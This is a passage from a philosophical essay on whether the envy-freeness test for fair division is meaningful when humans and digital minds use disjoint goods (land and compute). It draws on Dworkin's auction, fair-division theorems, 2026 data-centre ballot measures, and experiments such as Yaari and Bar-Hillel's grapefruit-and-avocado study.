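If humans may hold only land and digital minds only compute, the envy test between the two kinds passes as trivially as before. A digital mind may hold none of a human's 10 hectares, so it compares its own bundle with nothing, and any bundle is at least as good as nothing.

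The comparison with the charity excludes most waste. When somebody locks away 8,910 units of compute, each digital mind has 0.1 units and is allowed to hold the 8,910, so it envies the charity and the division fails. To pass, the locked-up compute can't exceed what a single digital mind has, so each must have at least 9,000 ÷ 901, or about 9.99 units. Lim and Teh (2026), in *Computing Feasible EF1 Allocations under Generalized Assignment Constraints*, call this comparison essential, since without it a division that gave nobody anything would count as fair. But it makes no difference on an island with only 90 units, because the charity there is empty.

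Another way to allow for such limits is to ignore the goods that a party could never receive. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (Biburger, Megow and Shahkarami, 2026) defines a strong form of envy that compares two parties only through items that could have gone to either of them. There are no such items between humans and digital minds. That paper and *Fair Orientations* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) also define a party's fair share by splitting each item equally among the parties eligible for it. On the island, the fair share is 10 hectares for each human and 10 units for each digital mind, even if somebody locks most of the compute away. If only 90 units exist, however, a digital mind's fair share is 0.1 units.

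### When feasibly envy-free divisions exist

If there are no limits on what each party may hold, giving everyone an equal part of each good is envy-free. But some parties may not be allowed to hold an equal part, so it isn't obvious that a feasibly envy-free division always exists. *Guaranteeing Envy-Freeness under Generalized Assignment Constraints* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proof that one does for divisible goods when each party has a limited capacity and each good takes up a certain amount of it.

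In 2026, Barman and colleagues extended the result to almost any limits, including a rule that digital minds may hold only compute. They cut every good into tiny pieces and start with all the pieces in the charity. As long as somebody envies part of the charity, they find an envied set of pieces with no smaller part that anybody envies. They give that set to a party who envies it and return that party's old bundle to the charity. When the process stops, no party's envy is greater than the value of one piece. Making the pieces ever smaller yields a division with no envy.

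Under capacity limits, some division is provably both feasibly envy-free and efficient if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. The island example doesn't need this theorem, because giving everybody 10 meets both conditions.

No procedure can always produce an efficient, envy-free division and also give everybody a reason to be honest. The proof uses two parties who both prefer the same good. Suppose the first party puts 80% of its total value on that good and the second puts 60%. An efficient, envy-free division must then give the first party between 62.5% and 83.3% of the good. If the procedure would give the first party only 62.5%, that party can claim to value the good at 70%, and the procedure must then give it at least 71.4%. If the procedure would give the first party more than 62.5%, the second party can gain by exaggerating how much it values the good. This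 problem could arise if humans and digital minds both wanted electricity, but a human who wants only land gains nothing by asking for compute.

Processors and houses often can't be divided, which makes envy harder to avoid. If one processor would suit two digital minds, at least one of them will envy whoever has it, or the charity if nobody does. Lim and Teh therefore use a weaker standard, under which a party may envy a bundle it could hold as long as removing one good from that bundle would end the envy. They prove that a computer can always find such a division quickly, in a number of steps that depends only on the number of parties and goods.

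Under a slightly stronger standard, removing one good from a pile must end a party's envy of everything it could take from that pile. Suppose a party can hold at most two goods and has one worth 100, while the charity contains four goods worth 51 each. Any two of those are worth 102, but removing either leaves only 51, so the division meets the weaker standard. It fails the stronger one because, after any one of the four is removed, the party could still take two others worth 102. Lim and Teh prove that finding a division that meets the stronger standard is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it.

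The weaker standard also allows a lot of waste. If each of 900 digital minds can use only one particular processor, and all 900 processors stay in a locked warehouse, the division passes. Each digital mind envies the charity only for the processor it can use, so removing that processor ends the envy.

Envy-freeness is also harder to guarantee when goods arrive one at a time. In *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints*, Cohen, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that no deterministic procedure that must permanently assign each good on arrival can guarantee any fixed approximation to feasible envy-freeness, even for two parties with the same capacity and values. Accepting a good uses capacity that a party may need later, while a rejected good goes to the charity, where it may cause envy. If the goods keep getting much more valuable, the procedure has to reserve some capacity for each new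 batch, and the capacity eventually runs out.

### Limits that people impose

All these results take as given the limits on what each party may hold. This is reasonable in Lim and Teh's example of a museum branch that lacks the floor space to display certain exhibits, but less reasonable when the limit is a law. Under Dworkin's test, the digital mind that might want its neighbour's garden could envy the neighbour. If a law bars digital minds from holding land, the garden is left out of the comparison and that envy no longer counts.

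Dror and colleagues mention another way to handle limits, which is to value each bundle by the most valuable part of it that a party is allowed to hold. A digital mind that wants a garden but isn't allowed to own one then has the same recorded values as a digital mind that doesn't care about gardens.

A legal limit can also defeat the comparison with the charity. Suppose the island has 9,000 units of compute, but a law caps each digital mind at 0.1 units. Together they hold 90 units, and the other 8,910 sit unused. Each digital mind may take at most 0.1 units from the unused compute, which is no better than what it has, so the division is feasibly envy-free. It is also efficient, if efficiency means only that no *permitted* division would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Repealing the cap would give each digital mind a hundred times as much compute and take nothing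 from any human.

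## Whether land and compute are separate goods

On the island as described so far, land and compute were separate goods from the start. Real compute comes from data centres, which stand on land and use electricity and water. If the same ground could have held either houses or data centres, before anyone applied the envy test somebody had already decided how much of each good there would be.

### Plovers' eggs and claret

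*Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* (May 1995) retells a version of this problem, Dworkin's example of plovers' eggs and claret. The divider trades the whole island for them and gives every survivor the same number of eggs and bottles, so nobody envies anybody. But one survivor hates both, and she now has nothing she wants. Louis, the man with expensive tastes, would be delighted, since he has learned to love both.

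The survivor who hates both plovers' eggs and claret passes the envy test trivially, just as a digital mind does when compared with a landowner. She wouldn't envy anyone, even if Louis had all the eggs and claret and she had none.

She objects to the trade because somebody swapped the island's pasture and woodland, which she could have used, for things she can't. May contrasts her with a survivor who wants nothing the island ever had. No division could have satisfied him, so he is unlucky, but nobody has treated him unfairly.

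May adds that the choice of lots can favour some tastes even if nobody trades anything away. Dworkin's auction deals with this by letting bidders ask the auctioneer to split a lot, but splitting lots can't reverse a trade of pasture for claret.

### The principle of abstraction

Dworkin returned to the problem in the third part of "What is Equality?" (1987). Iorns (1993), in *A Feminist Looks At Ronald Dworkin's Theory of Equality*, says that Dworkin stresses there that an auction's result depends on its baseline, which includes the form of the lots and the rules about what owners may do with them. Different baselines give different results, each of which may pass the envy test, so he needs another way to choose between them.

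His answer is the principle of abstraction, which is to auction resources "in as abstract a form as possible", meaning the form that gives bidders the most freedom to fit their purchases to their plans. Clay is more abstract than a jug in this sense, because a bidder can use clay to make either a jug or bricks but can't make bricks from a jug.

The rawest form of a good is usually, but not always, the most abstract. If nobody on the island can make processors, sand gives a digital mind fewer options than a finished processor does. The principle is therefore best read as concerning what bidders could actually do with each lot.

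The principle also affects how Dworkin measures the size of a share. He says the true opportunity cost of a resource is what others would pay for it in the more abstract auction. Only digital minds bid for finished compute, but the price of the land under a data centre also reflects bids from humans who would rather live there.

Otsuka (2004), in *Liberty, equality, envy, and abstraction*, doubts Dworkin's assumption that one division can be both free of envy and as sensitive as possible to people's plans, as Dye summarises the objection in *Dworkin and His Critics*. On the island, one division can be both, because the proof that equal purses rule out envy works for lots in any form. A conflict between the two aims would be more likely where that proof's conditions fail, for example where bidders don't all face the same prices.

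### Auctioning the raw land

Suppose the island with 100 humans and 900 digital minds had 2,000 hectares, all equally suitable for people or machines. Before the survivors divided anything, a building crew covered half of the land with data centres, at 9 units of compute per hectare, and took its equipment away. The survivors then had the 1,000 hectares and 9,000 units of compute from the earlier example. The auction gave each human 10 hectares and each digital mind 10 units, and nobody envied anyone else's share.

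The shares look very different when measured in raw land. A digital mind's 10 units took up about 1.11 hectares (10 ÷ 9), while each human has 10 hectares. If the survivors had divided the raw land this way while the crew was still there, every digital mind would have envied every human, because it could have had 90 units with a human's 10 hectares.

Suppose instead that the auctioneer sells the raw land before the crew builds anything. The 1,000 bidders spend 100,000 clamshells on 2,000 hectares, so a hectare costs 50 clamshells and each bidder gets 2 hectares. Each digital mind then asks the crew to build on its land, which gives it 18 units.

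| What the auctioneer sells | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets | Raw land behind a digital mind's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished land and compute | 10 hectares | 10 units | 1.11 hectares |
| Raw land | 2 hectares | 18 units | 2 hectares |

Both auctions pass the envy test, but in the second each human loses 8 hectares, or 80% of her land, while each digital mind gains 8 units of compute, an 80% increase.

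Equal budgets now matter between humans and digital minds too. If each digital mind had 1 shell instead of 100, it would get only about 0.18 hectares, or 1.65 units, while each human would get about 18.3 hectares, so the digital minds would envy the humans.

Humans also have a serious objection to auctioning raw land, which is that their share would shrink as the number of digital minds grew. That number didn't affect a human's share when the auctioneer sold finished goods, but each new bidder for raw land takes a little of it. With 9,900 digital minds, everyone would get only 0.2 hectares. Digital minds might be able to copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so an equal share for every copy could leave humans with almost nothing.

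Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, in a paper that Dye describes, suggest taxing parents for having children only when having them threatens to create a public bad. A digital mind that made a thousand copies of itself, each with a claim to land, would probably meet that condition. One remedy would be to make it share its 2 hectares with its copies, but this wouldn't help humans if the digital minds were already numerous when the survivors landed.

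### Compute that takes more than land

The example so far assumes that a data centre requires only the land it stands on. Suppose the crew also needed processors and steel, and traded land for them with a passing ship. If the crew gave up one hectare for each hectare it built on, the island must have started with 3,000 hectares to end up with the same finished goods. A digital mind's 10 units would have required 2.22 hectares of raw land instead of 1.11.

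More generally, if the crew gave up *s* hectares for each hectare it built on, the island started with 2,000 + 1,000*s* hectares. Dividing that land equally gives everyone 2 + *s* hectares. A digital mind has to trade part of its share for processors and steel and can build only on the rest, so it gets 9 × (2 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *s*) units.

| Hectares given up per hectare built on | Raw cost of 10 units | Raw auction: each human gets | Raw auction: each digital mind gets |
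|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 hectares | 2 hectares | 18 units |
| 1 | 2.22 hectares | 3 hectares | 13.5 units |
| 8 | 10 hectares | 10 hectares | 10 units |
| 17 | 20 hectares | 19 hectares | 9.5 units |

When *s* is 8, the raw auction gives everyone exactly what the auction of finished goods did. When *s* is higher, auctioning finished goods leaves the humans worse off instead, because the crew has used up more than an equal share of the island on compute. The principle of abstraction can therefore favour either side, depending on how much of the island it takes to make compute.

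In practice, land is a tiny part of that cost. Ballotpedia describes a $15 billion data centre campus that the developer Vantage planned for Port Washington, Wisconsin, to be operated by OpenAI and Oracle. It would cover 670 acres (about 271 hectares), at a cost of over $22 million an acre. Ordinary American farmland costs thousands of times less. A digital mind given only a field could hardly build anything on it.

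Much of the money spent on the campus pays for people's work and knowledge, which the island auction doesn't sell, so the cost doesn't mean that the campus has used up thousands of fields' worth of raw materials. Calculating a digital mind's raw share today would require pricing energy, metals and silicon as well as land, and deciding how to count the labour.

### Competition for land, electricity and water

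Electricity is probably a bigger source of competition than land. Ballotpedia gives an estimate of 3.5 gigawatts for the Port Washington campus, though other reports give 1.3. An average American home uses a little over one kilowatt, so the campus could use as much electricity as one to three million homes. Its land would hold fewer than 3,000 homes at ten per hectare.

Many Americans who live near planned data centres already see themselves as competing with them. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for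 certain developments.

The successful measures included five full bans and twelve partial ones. Eleven of the seventeen were in Ohio, which *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) identifies as the centre of the movement.

Some of the voters' reasons concerned competition for resources. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and a wish for local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to anger over utility costs and pollution. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, which is hostile to data centres, adds the strain on water supplies and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of people opposed building AI data centres in their area.

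Moving data centres away from cities may not end their competition with people for land and electricity. The Washington Examiner cites an estimate that over 1,500 data centres are in development, 67% outside urban areas. People live and farm in many of those places, and a remote data centre may still share a grid with a distant town.

The votes are good evidence that people feel this competition, but they don't measure how much land, power or water anybody loses. They also don't show humans competing with digital minds for shares, since companies own today's data centres and run them largely for human customers. Still, land and compute are not fully separate goods in the island example, because the same electricity can heat a house or run a processor.

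### When a law keeps the goods apart

A ban on building any more data centres can make land and compute separate again, and the test then passes trivially.

Dworkin's theory offers some protection against this. In Iorns's account, bidders must know before the auction what they will be free to do with their purchases, and the principle of abstraction creates a presumption that they may do as they like. Land that the buyer may build on is more abstract than the same land with a building ban, so the auctioneer should normally sell it without the ban.

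Dworkin allows exceptions for costs that some people impose on others. A rule against noisy generators near houses could qualify if it brought the division closer to equality in true opportunity costs. A ban meant only to keep land cheap for humans could not qualify, because it would stop digital minds from bidding and so hide the opportunity cost of the humans' land.

The motive for a ban can also matter. Dworkin considers racists who jointly buy land to keep Black people out, and he adds a principle of independence to prevent this. The principle aims to put victims of prejudice as close as possible to the position they would have been in without the prejudice. It would also apply if humans banned data centres because they disliked digital minds. The voters of 2026 had other reasons, and some of these, such as pollution, fit the exception for harms imposed on others.

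### Goods that stay disjoint

A defender of the trivial pass could reply that some goods are useful to only one group even in their raw form. Suppose half of the original 2,000 hectares is bare rock, where data centres can stand but nobody can live or farm. The other half is soft ground, which suits people but can't support a data centre. Selling the land raw would then make no difference, because each human would still get 10 hectares of soft ground and each digital mind would still get enough rock for 10 units.

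In this case the reply succeeds. If there were less rock, the digital minds would have less compute, but nobody would have turned something those minds could use into something they couldn't. Like May's survivor who wants nothing on the island, they would be unlucky but not wronged.

The reply weakens quickly if some of the land suits both groups. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 hectares of soft ground turn out to be firm enough for data centres. The digital minds now spend their 90,000 shells on the firm ground and the rock, at 60 shells a hectare. The humans spend their 10,000 shells on the remaining soft ground, at 20 shells a hectare. Each human gets 5 hectares and each digital mind gets 15. The humans have lost half their land because the digital minds can now use it and outbid them for it.

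For compute and land to be completely disjoint, humans and digital minds could not share any input scarce enough that using it left less for others. This includes electricity, water, metals and builders' labour. There could also be no market in which one side could profitably sell what the other wanted. Finally, the separation would have to come from the goods themselves, because if it came from a law or an earlier building decision, the same question would arise about that law or decision.

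Some things might be separate goods, such as a family's old letters, which may matter only to that family, or a digital mind's saved memories, which may be useful only to that mind. Neither has a raw form that an auctioneer could have offered to everyone instead.

Compute is much less likely to be a separate good, at least on Earth. A data centre in orbit might run on sunlight that humans have no use for, and once it was there, people on the ground might have no use for its processors either. But building and launching it would take metal, fuel and labour that humans could have used for other things. Humans and digital minds would therefore have to divide those inputs fairly before the launch, because afterwards any division would pass the envy test.

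## What people judge fair when one recipient cannot use a good

If almost any division between humans and digital minds passes the envy test, people who want to divide fairly have to choose on other grounds. Experiments can show which grounds people use, though not whether they are right to use them. In the most relevant experiment, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984, *On dividing justly*) asked people to divide fruit between two men, one of whom has no use for avocados.

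### Grapefruit and avocados

Jones and Smith have 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados to share. They value the fruit only for a certain vitamin, and each wants as much of it as possible. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men know all this, and they can't trade afterwards.

The 163 respondents each chose which of five divisions they thought most just. The two middle columns of the table show how much of the vitamin each man would get from his own share and from the other's.

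| Division | Jones: own share / Smith's | Smith: own share / Jones's | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 6 grapefruit and 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 600 / 600 | 8% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 600 / 600 | 900 / 300 | 0% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 800 / 400 | 800 / 400 | 82% |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 900 / 300 | 750 / 450 | 8% |
| Jones gets 12 grapefruit, Smith 12 avocados | 1,200 / 0 | 600 / 600 | 2% |

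Neither man would get more from the other's share in any row, so all five divisions pass the envy test. The test therefore can't explain why 82% of respondents chose the same one. That division gives each man 800 milligrams, the largest equal amount possible.

Dworkin's auction produces the division in the last row, which almost nobody chose. If each man has 120 clamshells, every piece of fruit sells for 10 shells. Jones spends all his shells on grapefruit, and Smith, who doesn't mind which fruit he gets, takes the avocados. Both spend the same amount, but Jones gets twice as much of the vitamin.

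Training in economics made little difference. Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost identical answers from two groups of economists and economics graduate students, one in the United States and one in Israel.

### When Smith gets less from each fruit

In a second version, Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each piece of fruit. Of 146 new respondents, 82% gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, which provides each of them with 400 milligrams. But Jones would get 800 milligrams from Smith's 8 grapefruit, so he envies Smith.

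This was the only division on the list that failed the envy test. The others either gave Jones and Smith identical shares or gave Jones 6, 8 or 12 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit. In each of those, Jones had at least as many grapefruit as Smith, and Smith had at least as many pieces of fruit as Jones.

A little algebra shows why equal vitamins can conflict with the test. Suppose Smith gets all the avocados, Jones gets *g* grapefruit, and Smith's body gets *r* milligrams from each piece of fruit. Jones doesn't envy Smith if

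100g ≥ 100(12 − g), which means g ≥ 6.

Smith doesn't envy Jones if

r(24 − g) ≥ rg, which means g ≤ 12.

Smith's rate *r* cancels out of the envy test, so Jones can receive anything from 6 to 12 grapefruit however badly Smith's body uses the fruit. The rate doesn't affect the auction either. If Smith gets 20 milligrams from each fruit, he still likes both kinds equally and bids as before, so he ends up with 240 milligrams while Jones has 1,200.

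Equal vitamins require 100g = r(24 − g), or

g = 24r ÷ (100 + r).

This is 8 when *r* is 50 and 4 when *r* is 20. It falls below 6 when *r* is less than a third of Jones's rate, and Jones then envies Smith if the two get equal vitamins.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried a rate of 9.1 milligrams, at which an equal split of vitamins would give Jones only 2 grapefruit. Support for that split fell to 38% of 52 respondents. It was still the most popular choice, but 27% gave Jones 6 grapefruit and Smith the rest, 17% chose identical shares, and 12% chose the auction's result.

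So 62% now chose a division that passes the envy test. Jones's loss explains this better than the test does, since most respondents had accepted his envy when Smith's rate was 20. At a rate of 20, cutting Jones from 6 grapefruit to 4 takes 200 milligrams from him and gives Smith 40. At 9.1, cutting him from 6 to 2 takes 400 and gives Smith only about 36.

### The same numbers as tastes

Other respondents saw the same numbers presented as the two men's tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either, or $0.20 in a second version.

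| Division | Vitamins, Smith at 50 | Tastes, Smith at 50 | Vitamins, Smith at 20 | Tastes, Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical shares | 8% | 9% | 4% | 12% |
| Jones gets 4 grapefruit, Smith the rest | not offered | not offered | 82% | 6% |
| Jones gets 6, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Jones gets 8, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% | 7% | 28% |
| Jones gets 9, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% | not offered | not offered |
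| Jones gets 12, Smith the avocados | 2% | 35% | 3% | 47% |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 122 | 146 | 102 |

The auction's result is now the most popular choice in both versions. Support for giving Jones only 4 grapefruit drops from 82% to 6%, although he prefers Smith's share just as clearly in both cases. The envy test gives the same result for both descriptions because it uses only each man's ranking of the shares, which doesn't change.

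A follow-up study, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), found a similar pattern. People gave more fruit to whoever got less out of each piece when the fruit met a need, but more to whoever got more out of each piece when it was for pleasure.

These answers are less damaging to Dworkin than they first appear. He deals with health separately from the bundle, so he could agree that Smith's poor metabolism calls for compensation. He refuses to compensate Louis for his expensive tastes, and most respondents didn't compensate Smith for enjoying fruit less. The taste versions are therefore the better test of the auction, and it does fairly well on them. But those answers don't show that respondents cared about equal budgets, because the same division also gives the grapefruit to the man who would pay more for them, and some respondents may have chosen it for that reason.

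### Whether compute is a need or a taste

Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that real cases are rarely labelled clearly as needs or tastes. They mention Dworkin's example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials. The materials might count as a need, a taste, or something else, such as a condition of doing productive work.

Compute is just as hard to classify. A digital mind can't think or act without some of it, which makes the first few units look like food. If the mind wants a thousand times as much to prove harder theorems, the extra looks more like the sculptor's marble.

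Speed falls somewhere between the two. A digital mind with half the compute might run at half the speed and so have half as many thoughts in a year. Most people would say that a human who lost half her waking hours to illness had an unmet need, but they would be judging by a rough idea of a normal human day. Digital minds may have no normal speed to compare with. One that has always run slowly, among other slow minds, might not be missing anything it needs.

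How people would divide compute could depend heavily on whether they see running time as a need or a taste. Suppose two digital minds share 12 units of compute, and one runs for 10 hours on a unit while the other runs for 2. If people treat running time as a need and equalise it, the efficient mind gets 2 units and the inefficient one gets 10, so that each runs for 20 hours. The efficient mind then envies the inefficient one, as Jones envied Smith. If people treat running time as a taste, the fruit experiment suggests that few would choose this division.

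The reason for the second mind's inefficiency would also matter. Smith didn't choose his metabolism, but a digital mind might be able to rewrite itself to use less compute. If it declined to do so even though it would lose nothing it cares about, its extra demand would look more like a taste. A mind that couldn't change the wasteful code its designers gave it would be more like Smith.

Compute is probably best treated as a need up to some level and a taste above it. A digital mind that can run for only one hour a year is surely below that level, but this view leaves open where the level is.

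### Choosing between divisions that pass

Later experiments examined the envy test more directly. For *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave 267 students at the University of Bonn a questionnaire about dividing goods between imaginary people. One problem had three goods and 5 units of money, which were worth the same to everyone. The names here are added.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
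|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Karl | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Lena | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Most students gave A to Ida, B to Karl and C to Lena. Lena would rather have A, which is worth 50 to her. Giving her the money would end her envy, while giving it to Karl would make each person's share worth 45 to them. Of the 223 students who divided the goods this way, 66% gave all the money to Karl and 15% gave it all to Lena.

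The envy test did seem to matter when equality couldn't settle the question. In another problem, two divisions were each worth 40, 52 and 52 to the same three people. Of the students, 12.5% chose the division that caused envy and 27.8% chose the one that didn't.

People bargaining over real money behaved similarly. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009), pairs of players divided four objects, and several rounds had two obvious solutions. One gave the players nearly equal payoffs, and the other left them 17 points apart. When the nearly equal solution was free of envy, 66 of 72 pairs agreed on it. When the nearly equal solution left one player envious and the unequal one didn't, 62 of 72 pairs still agreed on the nearly equal one, and 4 chose the other. Herreiner and Puppe call envy-freeness a "secondary" criterion, which matters when simpler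 ones don't decide the case.

The closest parallel to choosing among trivial passes is a study of rent, because all its options were free of envy. Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, worked with Spliddit, a website that assigns rooms to housemates and sets rents so that no one envies another. Usually many sets of rents would do this. A tenant's gain is what the room is worth to them minus the rent. In one case, an arbitrary set left three housemates with gains of $21, $186 and $825, and the tenant who gained $21 wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying." Another set gave each of them a gain of $344.

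Forty-six Spliddit users rated two sets of rents for a slightly altered version of their own household. One set was arbitrary, and the other maximized the gain of whoever gained least. They rated the second higher, both for themselves and for their housemates. The sample is small, and only 13% of invited users took part, but the result agrees with the larger experiments.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had 150 people imagine themselves as pirates sharing treasure. The study compared envy-free divisions with proportional ones, in which each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure by their own valuation. Envy-free divisions did better when people were asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, which is nearly the envy test itself. There was no clear difference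 when people were asked whether their share was acceptable.

*Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) studied divisions that look free of envy because some goods are hidden. Participants asked to swap less often under these divisions than under other approximations of the envy test, even after accounting for whether a swap would have benefited them. This makes the earlier worry about Reading A more pressing, since keeping a digital mind ignorant of a garden's value could make an unfair division look fair to it as well.

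### From fruit to land and compute

Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents were university applicants who had five minutes to answer the problem at the end of their entrance examination. The options showed how much of the vitamins each man would get, which may have made equal amounts stand out.

Offering a list of divisions to choose from can change answers a great deal, at least for language models. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave the Bonn problems to four models from 2024. In one problem, 33% of the students had chosen a division worth 45 to everyone, although another was worth 48, 60 and 52. When the models had to work out their own division, GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts and the other three never did. When they could pick from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal division more than 80%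 of the time.

The list probably matters less for the human results. The Bonn students had no list and still often chose equality. The fruit respondents could write in their own division, and most did so on one question where the researchers had listed unsuitable options by mistake.

A more serious limit is that Jones and Smith are both human and need the same vitamin. Nobody has a unit that measures both what a hectare does for a human and what a processor does for a digital mind. People might still equalise some figure. In another version of the fruit problem, the two men differed only in their beliefs about how much of the vitamin each fruit contained, and nobody knew the truth. Just over half of 145 respondents equalised the amounts the men believed they were getting, though the two beliefs couldn't both be right. People might be just as willing to equalise hours of waking life between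 humans and digital minds, whether or not an hour means the same thing to both.

The fruit problem also differs from disjoint uses because both men can use grapefruit, so respondents could help one by taking from the other. If Smith couldn't use grapefruit, Jones would get 1,200 milligrams from all the grapefruit and Smith 600 from all the avocados. Equalising their amounts would require throwing away 6 grapefruit. Some people might do that, as 70% of students in one of the Bonn problems threw away a good worth 5 to either person, leaving payoffs of 49 and 48 instead of 49 and 53. But that good was worth little, and the players who bargained for real money mostly avoided waste.

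None of these experiments had two goods that were each useful to only one party. In the closest version, Smith can use only avocados, while Jones needs grapefruit along with half as many avocados. Of 110 respondents, 38% gave Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600, and 37% gave them 800 each. In the original problem, only 2% chose the split of 1,200 and 600.

To reach 1,200 and 600 in this version, Jones has to get all the grapefruit and each man has to get 6 avocados. Respondents who chose this division may have thought it fair to split the fruit that both men could use and let Jones have the fruit that Smith could not use. If so, some people would not count a human's land against her when dividing things between her and a digital mind that had no use for land. They might still want to split the electricity equally.

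## Whether a trivial pass hides an injustice

Most people in the vitamin experiment had a clear favourite among divisions that all passed the envy test. They may have thought the others unjust, or only less good. A defender of the test would say that some divisions between humans and digital minds on the island may likewise be kinder than others, but if they all pass, nobody can complain of being given less than an equal share.

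One division that looks bad gives each of the 100 humans 10 hectares and each of the 900 digital minds 0.1 units of compute. If a digital mind needs a full unit to run continuously, 0.1 units keeps it running for only 2.4 hours a day. As before, neither kind can use the other's resource, and the two cannot trade.

### The argument for acquittal

The defence of this division has two premises and a conclusion:

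1. A party has a comparative complaint about a division only if it prefers somebody else's share to its own.
2. No digital mind prefers a human's share, and no human prefers a digital mind's.
3. Therefore, neither kind has a comparative complaint against the other.

Premise 2 is true here, as the proof for disjoint uses showed, and nothing a digital mind could learn about land would change that.

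Premise 1 is harder to judge. Clayton defends something close to it. He argues that I am not worse off than you merely because you have something I don't value, either for itself or for what it would bring me. In his example, David and Michael live in the same circumstances and both want to play football. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more to satisfy, and his welfare falls. But he is glad of the change and thinks his life is more successful than David's, so it would be odd to give him extra resources. Clayton concludes that a complaint has to be made in good faith, which means that people must use the same standard when they claim compensation as when they compare their lives with other people's.

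A digital mind with 0.1 units can meet that requirement. It may want to finish a proof, while its human neighbour wants to plant an orchard. She can work on the orchard all day, but the digital mind is off for nine-tenths of the time. It can say in good faith that its life is going worse than hers, even though it wants none of her land.

A simpler counterexample is a hospital ward where one patient needs insulin and another needs an asthma inhaler. The nurse gives the diabetic a full dose of insulin and the asthmatic a tenth of a dose from his inhaler. The asthmatic has no use for insulin, so he doesn't envy the diabetic, but he can still complain that the nurse met her need and not his.

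A defender could reply that the patient is complaining about the nurse, or about his unmet need, and not about the diabetic's share. That is reasonable, but then the argument shows only that no digital mind has a claim to a human's land and no human has a claim to a digital mind's compute. To show that the whole division is just, the defender would also have to claim that a division is unjust only if someone wants someone else's share, which is hard to believe given the ward example.

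### The case against outside measures

An alternative to the envy test is to measure how well off each party is and compare the results. Parr (2018), in *How to Identify Disadvantage*, calls this the Metric Test and argues that the envy test is better. In Parr's version of the envy test, people are disadvantaged if and only if they envy someone else's opportunities. Parr objects that whoever applies the Metric Test usurps the judgement of the people being ranked, disrespects them and burdens them.

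If an official on the island scores each hectare and each unit of compute at 1 point, a human has 10 points and a digital mind has 0.1. By choosing this scale, she decides what matters in other people's lives, which they should decide themselves. She tells a digital mind that it is badly off even if it is content with 2.4 hours a day. Begon (2021), in *Disadvantage, disagreement, and disability*, notes that offering compensation in such cases can be paternalistic and insulting. Someone also has to provide the compensation. If the official instead scores a unit of compute at 1,000 points, each digital mind has 100 points, and the digital minds owe the humans compensation for lacking compute, which no human wants.

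These are good objections to the official, but they don't apply to a digital mind that complains on its own behalf and by its own standard. Parr's wording might even support its complaint, since a digital mind that doesn't envy the opportunity to own land may well envy the opportunity to spend all day on what one cares about.

The defence has two further arguments because humans and digital minds use different resources. The first is that a human's 10 hectares have no opportunity cost for the digital minds, because none of them wants land.

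The other argument is that no transfer of these goods could help anybody. The digital minds would still run for only 2.4 hours a day if every human gave them 9 hectares. Redistributing the land could narrow the gap only by making the humans worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Together, these arguments seem decisive against any claim to the land itself, but only if the land has no other use. They fail if the same land or electricity could have been used to produce compute.

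### Rich and poor without envy

A critic might say that the digital minds are the island's poor, whether or not they envy anyone. Feldman and Weiman (1979) studied how closely differences in wealth match differences in envy in *Envy, Wealth, and Class Hierarchies*. They consider envy more fundamental because people want goods, not net worth, but wealth is easier to measure.

It can be proved that in an efficient division, nobody envies a person who is equally wealthy or poorer, where wealth means the market value of a person's bundle. A poorer person may or may not envy a richer one. The rankings by envy and by wealth match exactly if tastes are similar enough that, whenever A doesn't envy B, every bundle that would be an improvement for A would also be an improvement for B. Humans and digital minds don't meet this condition, because an extra hectare of land improves a human's bundle but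 does nothing for a digital mind.

Their proofs also assume that everyone holds some of every good, which fixes a single set of relative prices. When humans and digital minds can't use each other's goods, many sets of prices fit the same division, as in the auctions with different purses. If a hectare and a unit of compute each cost 10 clamshells, a human's bundle is worth 100 shells and a digital mind's is worth 1. If the unit of compute costs 10,000 shells instead, a digital mind's bundle is worth 1,000, which makes the digital minds richer than the humans.

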